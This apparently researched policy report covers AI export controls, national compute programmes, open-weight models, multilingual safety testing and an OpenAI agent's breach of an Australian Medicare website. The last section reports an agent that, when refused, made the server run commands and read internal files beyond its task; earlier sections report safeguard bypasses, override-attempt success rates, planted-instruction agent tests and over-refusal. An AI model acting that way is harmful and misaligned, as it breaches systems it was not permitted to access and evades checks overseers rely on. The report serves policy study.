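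The US government applied similar reasoning to a finished model in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The White House adviser David Sacks said a testing partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards to the underlying hacking abilities, according to *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) by the Australian think tank ASPI. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access. A bank in Toronto therefore faced the same restriction as a terrorist group, which is far broader than what Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

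The comparison with uranium is weakest on the link between chips and capability. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to train a model and its benchmark scores. Compute is therefore a good guide to which of today's models is strongest, but a particular capability may not always need as much compute as it did at first, because developers keep finding ways to train with less. Smugglers have also brought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips into China, by Epoch AI's estimate. Chip controls can slow the spread of a capability despite smuggling, but they protect people only for a time.

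### The case for national capability

The June order gave supporters of national AI their clearest example of the risks of depending on foreign AI. It lasted 18 days, until the Commerce Department revoked it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The administration reportedly planned no exemption, even for G7 allies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared reliance on a handful of models to the weaknesses that the 2008 financial crisis exposed. DW reports that OpenAI also faced a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

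Governments have lost access to other foreign technology in this way. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* describes how the satellite company Planet Labs, at the White House's request, stopped releasing most images of Iran and the surrounding war zone.

The order did limited damage. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone, so users in the United States lost access along with those abroad. Many cybersecurity experts argued that other American and Chinese models could do similar work, and a bank that also had an account with another developer could have switched to its models. Switching between American developers would not help if Washington restricted all of them at once, and the request to OpenAI suggests it might.

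Sudden loss of access is only one complaint. Vashistha (2026) objects in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. *Geopolitical realignment and the Global South AI divide* (2026), an opinion article in South Africa's Mail & Guardian, argues that countries that use AI software without controlling any hardware are in a "dependency trap", because they pay foreign companies for services built partly on their own data.

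Building a national frontier model is an expensive way to solve most of these problems. Contracts with several suppliers protect a country against losing one of them, and its researchers can inspect an open-weight model that someone else built. The case for building is strongest if every foreign supplier might cut the country off at once, or if the country needs something nobody will sell.

South Korea is preparing for that possibility in cybersecurity. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that the country's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced a plan on 16 July 2026 to have a national cybersecurity model by the end of the year. Engineers will train models that South Korea already has on more security data, which costs much less than training a new model from scratch. The real test of the plan is whether the resulting model can find the flaws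 that Mythos finds. South Korea also hopes to build a general frontier model one day, but analysts told Park that it still lags in software, computing capacity and experience of large-scale training. It ranked third in the world for notable models in 2025, so most other countries would start much further behind.

The British think tank Chatham House wants middle powers such as South Korea, Canada and Britain to have more control over AI, but it doesn't advise them to build rivals to Mythos. Its *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says the next such advance is unlikely to come from outside the United States and China, and that building AI infrastructure at home has little to do with defending against cyberattacks. A country could instead align itself with one superpower, offering data or energy in return for access, but that wouldn't guarantee it the best models in a crisis.

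Chatham House prefers coordination. The existing network of safety institutes could share warnings and support teams that respond to attacks across borders. Countries could also negotiate as a group with AI companies, which want their trust as customers and have their own reasons to prevent widespread disruption. Coordination would cost far less than building a frontier model, but the companies could still refuse, and a group of poor countries with few paying customers would have less bargaining power than Canada or Japan.

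An earlier paper, Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), adds two options. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain that others need, or use AI from several countries so that no one country can cut it off. The paper describes some dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable.

### What national programmes have bought

Gill and Dhar write in *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure* that India's government has committed to offering 38,000 GPUs at subsidised rates. Computer Weekly's *AI’s next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley* reports that one Indian company, Yotta, supplies more than half of the national programme's compute. It also describes a 12,000-GPU network that Cassava Technologies is installing in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, and a site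 in north-eastern Brazil with 500 megawatts of power reserved for a government-backed AI centre.

The Computer Weekly figures come from the founder of an AI infrastructure company in Abu Dhabi, who has an interest in showing that such projects are succeeding. Some of the figures also look out of date. According to the article, Yotta has just over 16,000 H100s, less than half of 38,000. The article also refers to the end of 2025 as in the future, although it describes an event from February 2026.

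Even on generous assumptions, the programmes are small next to a large American company. Five of these companies own 71% of the world's AI compute. Stanford HAI estimates the world total at 17.1 million H100s, which would give the five about 2.4 million each on average. They include Google and Meta, which both build frontier models.

| Programme | Size | Share of one large company's average |
|---|---|---|
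| India's subsidised compute | 38,000 GPUs | 1.6% |
| Cassava's African network | 12,000 GPUs, not all installed | 0.5% |
| Brazil's reserved site | 500 megawatts, enough for roughly 350,000 H100s | 14%, if full |

The table treats every GPU as an H100 and allows 1.4 kilowatts for each one in Brazil, including cooling. At $30,000 a chip, filling the Brazilian site would cost about $10.5 billion, roughly two and a half times what Brazil plans to spend on all its AI policy by 2028. Private investors would have to supply most of the chips and would then have a say in how people use them. American cloud companies, by contrast, plan to invest more than the economic output of many countries, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026).

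These programmes are much too small to compete at the frontier but large enough for serious safety research. The 70-billion-parameter training run that would take 17 days on a thousand H100s would take about 11 hours on India's 38,000 chips, if they were all H100s and all available. Even a few hundred chips set aside for universities would make such experiments possible.

Local control has also had some practical benefits. In February 2026 the Indian government's translation service, Bhashini, moved from foreign cloud companies to Yotta, an Indian one, and reportedly ran about 40% better. Bhashini translates between 11 Indian languages, so its staff have data and skills that a safety test in those languages would need.

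### Whether poorer countries can afford it

The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) argues that most developing countries already have too much public debt for costly AI programmes, and that governments often measure the full cost of these programmes poorly. According to the paper, adoption is a better opportunity, which means improving governance and making it easier for businesses to use existing AI.

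In many developing economies, wages and debt payments take up to 80% of public spending, according to Sirimanne and Tesfachew's *How developing countries can make the most of AI*, which recommends using the frontier models that already exist. Data centres also bring costs that may not appear in an AI budget. India, for example, has offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047. The World Bank warns that countries could undercut one another with such offers until the public carries most of the risk and companies keep most of the profit. IFC's *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* reports that expanding data-centre capacity also tends to become expensive faster in upper-middle-income countries than in rich ones.

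The World Bank's chief economist argues in *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that countries don't need large models or big data centres to benefit from AI. Small, cheap tools can bring medical or farming advice to people with basic phones.

Gill, who is the United Nations' technology envoy, and Dhar reply that adoption stalls without infrastructure. They compare two engineers working on the same harvest forecasts for West Africa. The one in London can try a new version every thirty minutes, while the one in Lagos may wait days. They propose sharing chips across borders, following the example of particle physics, where a computing grid links 170 centres in 42 countries and serves more than 12,000 scientists. The grid needed common rules for access and scheduling as well as machines, and without such rules a researcher in Accra would get little use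 from Indian chips.

The Lagos engineer needs faster access to chips, and it doesn't much matter whether they are in Nigeria. This reply therefore supports shared or rented compute better than a data centre in every country. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* proposes that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund help pay for AI infrastructure. If they lent the money, it would add to the debt that worries the Center for Global Development.

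Adopting AI without any local expertise is also risky. The World Bank itself considers importing tools insufficient, and wants countries to adapt them to local languages and institutions and to keep several suppliers. Some countries may also benefit from building small models. Models trained from scratch on local languages now perform better in those languages than some others, a Mr Nayyar told The National (2026) in an interview about the World Bank's findings. A government that buys AI systems also needs people who can tell when one is faulty and have the authority to reject it. Kenya had experts who warned against its health-premium model, but bought it anyway. Hiring a few testers and giving them that authority costs far less than building a data centre.

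### Open-weight models as a third route

Open-weight models offer much of the benefit expected from a national programme at a small fraction of the price, because someone else pays for the training. Once a hospital has a model on its own server, no foreign government can switch it off, and local researchers can study its internal workings or train it further in their own language. If each of Cassava's 12,000 GPUs has as much memory as an H100, together they could hold around 480 copies of a trillion-parameter model, at 25 GPUs per copy.

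The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, which is close enough for most uses. ASPI reports that American software developers and smaller technology companies are adopting Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and MiMo for programming and office work, often at a fraction of the price of American services. Many run them on their own machines or through American cloud companies. These models should appeal even more to a company in Dhaka that has to pay in dollars than to firms in California that can buy any model.

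The supply of open-weight models may not last. The World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. ASPI cites a former employee of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, who warns that some Chinese developers may release fewer open models if they can't find a way to make money from them. A country that relies on open-weight models can keep the ones it has, but its access to better ones depends on a few companies in other countries.

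A hospital or ministry that runs an open-weight model independently of its developer has to add its own filters and install each update, whereas the company behind a closed model can fix a weakness for every user at once. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and Hendrycks and colleagues say open-weight AI increases the risk of terrorism. Countries with few testers gain the most from free downloadable models but are the least able to check them.

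Countries still need such checks when a developer is from a friendly country. After the June order, European politicians called for more support for the French company Mistral, which publishes the parameters of many of its models. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested four versions of Mistral's models and found that they scored below 40% at detecting Russian propaganda and sometimes cited sanctioned pro-Russian sources. Other leading models did better. The institute, in a country of 1.4 million people, found a fault that matters a great deal to Estonians and that testers in Paris might never have looked for.

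### How long capability stays contained

Much of the dispute depends on how long a dangerous capability stays with the developers who first build it. If they could contain it for ten years, the world would have time to prepare, and spreading it early would be reckless. But if anyone who wants it can get it within six months, restrictions mostly keep it from people who obey the law.

Cybersecurity provides some early evidence. Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Mythos in April 2026, and OpenAI had its own restricted cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, by the start of June. Other developers can therefore catch up within a few months at most. But both companies are American and restricted access, so the capability had spread without reaching the public. The claim that Chinese models can do similar work is more worrying for supporters of restriction, since many Chinese developers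 publish their models. However, the claim came from experts who were arguing against the June order, and they did not say the Chinese models were equally skilled at these tasks.

Any restriction that relies on compute alone will eventually stop working as training costs fall. Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train today and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year. After two years it would cost about $110 million, which many governments could pay. After five years it would cost about $4 million, which a criminal group could pay. If the cost only halved each year, it would be about $31 million after five years. Theft or an open-weight release could give others the model sooner, at any time.

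Delaying the spread of powerful AI helps only if people use the time to prepare. Chatham House expects cyber defences to need years to catch up with AI-assisted attacks, so a delay of a few months would not be enough even if every bank and hospital began its repairs at once. These defenders would also need good tools, which is an argument for giving them early access. In biology, by contrast, limiting access to very few people would do the rest of the world little harm, because almost no clinic needs a model that can help design a virus.

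Safety institutes could measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones by giving every new model the same tests of dangerous capability and recording when each kind first passes. A gap of five years in biology and five months in hacking, for example, would support strict limits on the help models give with biology and early access to new models for cyber defenders in every country.

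## Whether safeguards work equally well across languages and settings

Strict limits on the help a model gives with biology protect people only if the model applies them in every language it understands. Most tests since 2025 have found that safeguards work less well outside English. The gap varies widely between models, and a few did as well or better in other languages.

A safeguard can fail by letting a harmful answer through or by making the model refuse a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal. In a language the model handles poorly, it may also misinterpret a harmful request and give an irrelevant answer. A test that counts only harmful answers would score that as a success, even though the model might answer the same request harmfully once its Hausa or Yoruba improved.

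### Why a safeguard may weaken outside English

Models learn most languages from far less text than English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that French, one of the better represented languages, makes up only 4.3% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large collection of web text used in training. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) notes that twelve South Asian languages have comparatively little good digital text despite having over 1.2 billion speakers.

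Safety datasets are mostly in English too. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which 113 of 144 were only in English. According to *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), a 2025 survey of nearly 300 safety publications found that the gap between languages was widening and that even widely used languages other than English received little attention. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) excluded studies that dealt only with English, but English was still the most common language in the rest, partly because researchers use it as the baseline for comparison.

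Safety training in English can carry over to other languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found evidence that models work out the meaning of an answer in a form close to English, whatever language the user writes in. If so, a model trained in English to refuse a harmful request should also refuse it in Swahili, provided it correctly connects the Swahili with the English meaning. In a language it handles poorly, the model may fail to connect a dangerous phrase with the requests it learned to refuse. The paper presents this link to safety only as a possibility.

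Some harms also depend on local language and law. In Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking in some local languages translates literally as "thrown away water", so a health chatbot could miss an emergency. One question in the governments' joint test treated copying T. S. Eliot's work as a copyright violation, but the request was harmless in Canada, where his copyright had expired in 2016.

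### The joint test in ten languages

That test took place in the months before February 2025. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, answered questions in English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili.

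The full English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were attempts to make the model ignore its instructions, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in all. A third model graded each answer as acceptable (safe and relevant) or not. People who knew the language then checked the grades, and the reported rates are based on their judgement.

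Vij and colleagues call the two models A and B without saying which is which. On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Model A stayed above 80% in every language and Model B above 60%, and no language fell more than about 10% to 15% below English. Mandarin and Japanese trailed English, so a large supply of text doesn't guarantee equal protection.

Safeguards against attempts to override the model's instructions were the weakest. In Japan's analysis, such attempts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%. But English did worse than other languages on privacy, trailing the best of them by up to 14 percentage points. French was within about one point of English on average, though it did worse on override attempts and better on requests for private information.

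In 21 of 496 cases, the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not. For example, when a user asked what to do about a neighbour making unlicensed firearms, the English answer advised avoiding the neighbour and telling the authorities, while the Farsi answer advised talking to the neighbour directly. Only one person judged the Farsi answers, so another judge might have counted somewhat more or fewer such cases.

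In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. Some answers repeated the question, switched to English or included part of the harmful information before a refusal. One answer included a secret word after a refusal to reveal it. Kenya's testers judged the Swahili answers, but Adan and colleagues note that the testers didn't choose the models or the measures.

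### How often automatic graders agreed with people

Nobody can read millions of answers, so developers and researchers usually have another model grade them. In the joint test, people disagreed with the automatic grader on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages.

| Language | Answers on which people and the grader disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
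| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| The other four, including English and Swahili | 5% or less |

The grader often missed answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. On one set of Japanese prompts, the two models gave 800 answers, and people judged 111 of them unacceptable. The grader missed 59 of those and never rejected an answer that people had accepted. A developer who relied on it would have reported 6.5% of answers as unacceptable instead of 13.9%.

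The low figure for Swahili is surprising, since models know far more Japanese. One possible reason is that the people checking the answers could see the automatic grades, which may have influenced them. The Japanese team recommended hiding the grades in future tests. Each institute also checked its own languages, so some differences between languages could reflect how strict the checkers were.

The exercise had other limits. Most results come from a single run, and both models are now old. They are also open-weight, so the results show little about closed models with additional filters.

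### When a model carries out tasks

A later joint exercise tested AI agents in nine languages, dropping Cantonese and Malay and adding Hindi. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* describes 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction.

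One model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. The other passed between 14% and 35% and averaged 23%. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, but that lead came from the stronger model. The testers found no consistent pattern by language across task types.

A gap between languages may still exist. With 156 tasks, chance alone could move a pass rate near 40% up or down by about 8 points. The pass rate also combines several kinds of failure: committing fraud, refusing a harmless task and not using tools properly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. An agent that lacks the skill to complete a fraud today may be able to after an upgrade, so these results are a poor guide to the safety of more capable agents.

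Grading agents was harder than grading chatbots. This time the human checkers' main worksheet did not show the automatic grades. The checkers disagreed with one automatic grader on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and with the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement tended to be highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. In most languages the automatic graders were more lenient than the checkers.

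### Tests in African languages

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared English with Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and Xhosa. It used up to 986 prompts per language, some translated from an American test and others written about African places and institutions. An automatic grader labelled each answer to a harmful request as harmful, a refusal or off-target, meaning the model neither helped nor clearly refused. The table shows results for some of the models as percentages of answers.

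| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Off-target, English | Off-target, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 56.3 | 17.8 | 3.8 | 44.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.5 | 23.5 | 79.0 | 60.7 | 4.5 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 90.7 | 83.1 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Grok-4 | 23.1 | 9.0 | 72.1 | 78.7 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 2.4 | 76.0 | 53.6 | 21.9 | 44.0 |
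| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 81.0 | 43.4 | 5.0 | 24 |

GPT-3.5 gave slightly fewer harmful answers in African languages than in English, but mainly because it often misunderstood the request. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much newer model, gave more than twice as many harmful answers in African languages as in English. Grok-4 did better in African languages on both harmful answers and refusals. Companies therefore differ widely in how well their safeguards carry over between languages, and a newer model isn't always better than an older one from another company.

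These rates don't measure how often ordinary users receive harmful answers, because the prompts include deliberately difficult ones and Akinode and colleagues discarded some that GPT-5.2 easily refused. Native speakers labelled 1,500 of the answers and agreed with the automatic grader less often in languages with less training text.

Two studies of African languages show that refusal rates can be misleading. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, according to an automatic count. But 96% of these refusals were of poor quality, and the model often hadn't engaged with the question. It was also unhelpful on 74% of harmless Hausa prompts. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), by contrast, Llama 3.1 8B and two other models never refused a harmful prompt in Yoruba. Poor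 comprehension seems to explain both results, and the studies may simply have counted meaningless answers differently.

The Yoruba result also helps explain why Llama 3.1 8B gave few unsafe answers in Yoruba in Gaikwad's small test in Bengaluru. A model that never refuses can still give few harmful answers if it can't understand the requests. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, understood the prompts well and still gave few harmful answers in English, Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin.

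Many chatbots also rely on a guard model, a separate filter that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on about 1,000 prompts in each of ten African languages, labelled by native speakers. It rated each filter by its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe requests the filter catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Nearly half of the filters scored 53% or less. Random guessing would score around 50%, because about half the prompts were unsafe.

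General chatbots classified the requests better than the specialised filters. A company that adds a filter designed for English may therefore get little extra protection in Twi or Wolof. However, Grok-3 wrote the scenarios and prompts, and although native speakers checked them, real users may phrase their requests differently.

### Tests in South Asian languages

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested ten models on 500 prompts in each of twelve languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Urdu and Nepali. Native speakers translated the prompts, which covered caste, religion, health, politics and other subjects; 125 of them were harmless. An automatic grader marked 18.7% of the 60,000 answers as unsafe.

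The rate of unsafe answers varied widely between models. It was 1% for Grok-3, 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 20.7% for GPT-4o Mini. Two small, older models, Qwen 1.5 and Mistral 7B, gave unsafe answers almost half the time. Without those two, the average falls from 18.7% to 11.5%, so the overall average overstates how often leading models give unsafe answers.

The study found that a model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in all twelve languages only 12.8% of the time. A model can be fairly consistent and still score badly on this measure, because one different label out of twelve counts as disagreement. For example, if each language independently matched the usual label 85% of the time, all twelve would match only about 14% of the time.

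The answers still differed between languages. Those in Hindi and Marathi were more often safe, while Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and unclear answers. GPT-4o, which graded the answers, labeled the response to a question about whether Brahmins are superior to other castes "unsafe" in English and Hindi but "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. Some of this variation may come from the grading. On a sample of 3,000 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with bilingual readers was 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

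### Harmless requests that models refuse

A chatbot that refuses to answer doesn't help a mother in Punjab who asks about a child's medicine. In the South Asian test, models refused roughly 4% to 9% of harmless requests, but Mistral 7B refused 61.6% in Punjabi. It also gave unsafe answers to almost half of all prompts, so frequent refusals don't show that a model is careful.

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) looked for a less visible problem, in which a model answers a harmless question but leaves out useful details because the question sounds dangerous. They compared four open-weight models with versions of the same models whose refusal behaviour had been removed. Both versions answered harmless but sensitive-sounding questions in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, with 300 questions per language. Another model then chose the more helpful answer.

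The "safety cost" in a language is the share of questions on which the version without safeguards gave the more helpful answer. The extra cost for people who don't use English is:

extra cost = safety cost in their language − safety cost in English

If the version without safeguards won 55% of comparisons in Korean and 45% in English, for example, the extra disadvantage for Korean speakers would be 10 percentage points.

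In most cases, safeguards reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English, and many people using those languages also got less protection from harmful answers. Even in Chinese, where protection was nearly as good as in English, most of the models lost more helpfulness. Qwen3 lost little helpfulness in some languages, but only because its safeguards often failed to respond there. On two of the three question sets, refusals explained little of the extra loss, and the answers were mostly less complete or less practical.

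The comparison depends on whether removing refusals changes anything else about a model. Yoon and colleagues checked whether removing them harmed performance in some languages more than others, and repeated the safety training on matched models. The result matters for fixing the gap, because a developer that makes a model more cautious in Thai could stop some harmful answers and still leave Thai speakers worse off overall.

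### Whether the gap has narrowed

*AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) recounts that in 2023, researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time with harmful requests in languages that have little training text. Later tests used different prompts and counted success differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable with that figure. The TukaBench results are better evidence of a trend because they include several generations of OpenAI models.

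From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, the share of answers in African languages that were harmful fell from 23.5% to 9.3%, and the gap with English halved from 7 percentage points to 3.5. But the rate in English fell by a larger proportion. GPT-4o gave harmful answers 1.4 times as often in African languages as in English, and GPT-5.2 gave them 1.6 times as often.

Misunderstanding has also become less common. GPT-3.5 gave off-target answers 44% of the time in African languages, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2. The gap therefore seems to have narrowed in OpenAI's leading models, but it is still wide in Claude Haiku 4.5, a recent model from another major developer. TukaBench did not cover models released since, such as GPT-5.6 and Fable 5.

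### What a small difference means at scale

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day in Swahili, and one in a thousand, or 10,000, is harmful. If it answers 5.8% of the harmful requests, as GPT-5.2 did in English, it gives 580 harmful answers a day. If it answers 9.3%, as GPT-5.2 did in African languages, it gives 930. The difference is 350 a day, or about 128,000 a year.

Over-refusal affects many more people than harmful answers do, because nearly all requests are harmless. If the chatbot wrongly refuses 0.5% of harmless requests in English and 1% in Swahili, the difference means about 50,000 more wrong refusals every day. But a developer can't compare the two failures by count alone, because most wrong refusals are only a nuisance, while a single harmful answer could help someone commit a serious crime.

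### How well the remedies work

Training on local languages can help a great deal. Azime and colleagues used their African prompts to train small filters that performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. They also trained a tool to recognise refusals, which improved average performance by 43.9% over existing tools. The core training set had only about 950 prompts per language, so a university could afford to build something similar. The test prompts were made in the same way as the training prompts, so the gains could be smaller with real users.

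Including a language in a model's general training isn't enough to make the model safe in that language. Aya 101's training data included Yoruba, but the model understood Yoruba prompts poorly and never refused a harmful one. Developers also can't count on English safety training to carry over to other languages. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* describes research in which English training against bias and toxic language partly worked in other languages, but often made the writing worse.

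Translating one English test set into many languages is an efficient way to start, but the translations need checking. In the South Asian study, reviewers replaced 28 of the 720 translations they examined. Translated tests also miss local dangers. In TukaBench, models refused harmful requests least often when the requests mentioned African people, places and institutions, so a literal translation of an American test could make a model look safer than it is.

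Local readers can catch what automatic graders miss, as they did with the 59 Japanese answers. But they cost more and don't always agree. In the joint test, a French reader rejected an answer about disabling copyright protection, while an English reader accepted a similar one. Having several people judge each answer, as TukaBench did, reduces the influence of any one reader.

### Results by language

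Outside researchers can compare only the models and languages they have the time and money to test. Developers could settle much of the question by publishing safety results for every major model in each language. They would need to report how often the model gives harmful answers, wrongly refuses harmless requests and misunderstands the request. Without the last figure, a model that barely understands Hausa would look safe.

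India's Abhishek Singh said at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that major AI companies had agreed to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests of performance in many languages. Usage data would show which languages need testing most. But a model can translate or do arithmetic well in Hindi and still have weak safeguards in that language, so the tests would also have to cover safety.

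Microsoft's Natasha Crampton described how hard it is to extend careful testing to thousands of languages. Africa alone has more than 2,000, and the Masakhane African Language Hub works on 50 of them. Testing one language would take only 50 hours in total if three native speakers each judged 500 answers at two minutes per answer. At that rate, testing all 50 of Masakhane's languages would take 2,500 hours, a little more than one person's working year. A sample of 500 answers in each language would be just large enough to distinguish a gap the size of GPT-5.2's 3.5 points from chance.

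## Whether risks reach countries that do not build frontier AI

Better testing in Hausa or Hindi would help people who use a chatbot in those languages, but not people harmed by a model they never used. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian government website while doing research that nobody in the government had requested. Australia builds no frontier models, so the case is a good test of whether risks spread to countries that do little of the safety work.

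### How an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare website

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. The agency that runs it, Services Australia, kept a separate website where researchers could look up Medicare statistics. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare site between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

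When the site refused some of its requests, the agent found another way in. OpenAI later explained that the agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. The information it obtained included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

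Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor, which seems fair. But the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so Australia did not have the protection that customers in every country share when they use a finished product. Avoiding OpenAI's products would not have helped Australia either, since the agent needed only a website that was open to the internet.

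### Twelve weeks without a warning

OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August, during a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face and other platforms in July. The dates below are Australian.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare site | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
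| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the site offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least four weeks before it told anyone in Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Australia to answer questions at a parliamentary hearing in October, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that it is better to pass on partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

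The delay left the flaw open to anyone else who found it. Kwon called the break-in "not super-sophisticated", so a criminal could probably have done the same. The government's own monitoring had also failed throughout that time. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

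Australia then added to the delay. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for security tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Staff took the site offline five days after the email arrived. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that attackers now need only about 10 hours to exploit a newly found flaw, down from about two and a half years in the past. If that is even roughly right, attackers could exploit a new flaw well within five days.

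Australia had opened an AI Safety Institute early in 2026, but Services Australia didn't contact it. On 19 September someone in the responsible minister's office texted to ask whether the agency had involved the institute, and the agency's security chief replied that it had not. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company's email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, but it is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach at the time. A country can have a safety institute and personal contact with the developer and still learn of a breach late if nobody has agreed who must tell whom.

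Later findings made the incident look somewhat worse. In September, Marles described the agent's dealings with three other Australian sites as entirely normal. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state government websites. The failed attempt on the health institute's data doesn't sound normal either, even if the agent obtained only public information.

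### What Australia could do about it

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to Australia's parliament that companies could decide for themselves whether to notify the government of a breach. Both said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

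The recommendations are more tentative than the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation that the government "consider" making reporting mandatory. Others suggest protecting companies that disclose near misses and exploring a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The government released the recommendations without the review's findings, so other countries can copy the proposed rules but can't learn much about what went wrong.

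OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the breach. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Even so, Australia got more from OpenAI than many countries could expect. Albanese complained to Altman directly, a senior executive came to Sydney, and the company apologised in public. A country with fewer paying customers and less influence in Washington might have received little more than the email. An Australian reporting law would not oblige OpenAI to warn Fiji about a breach there, though the company could choose to apply the same procedure everywhere.

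### Other victims abroad

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. It was still searching its records for more in October. The total doesn't show how many victims were outside the United States, or whether any were in poorer countries. The attack on Hugging Face is a weaker example of harm crossing a border because the company's head office is in New York. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

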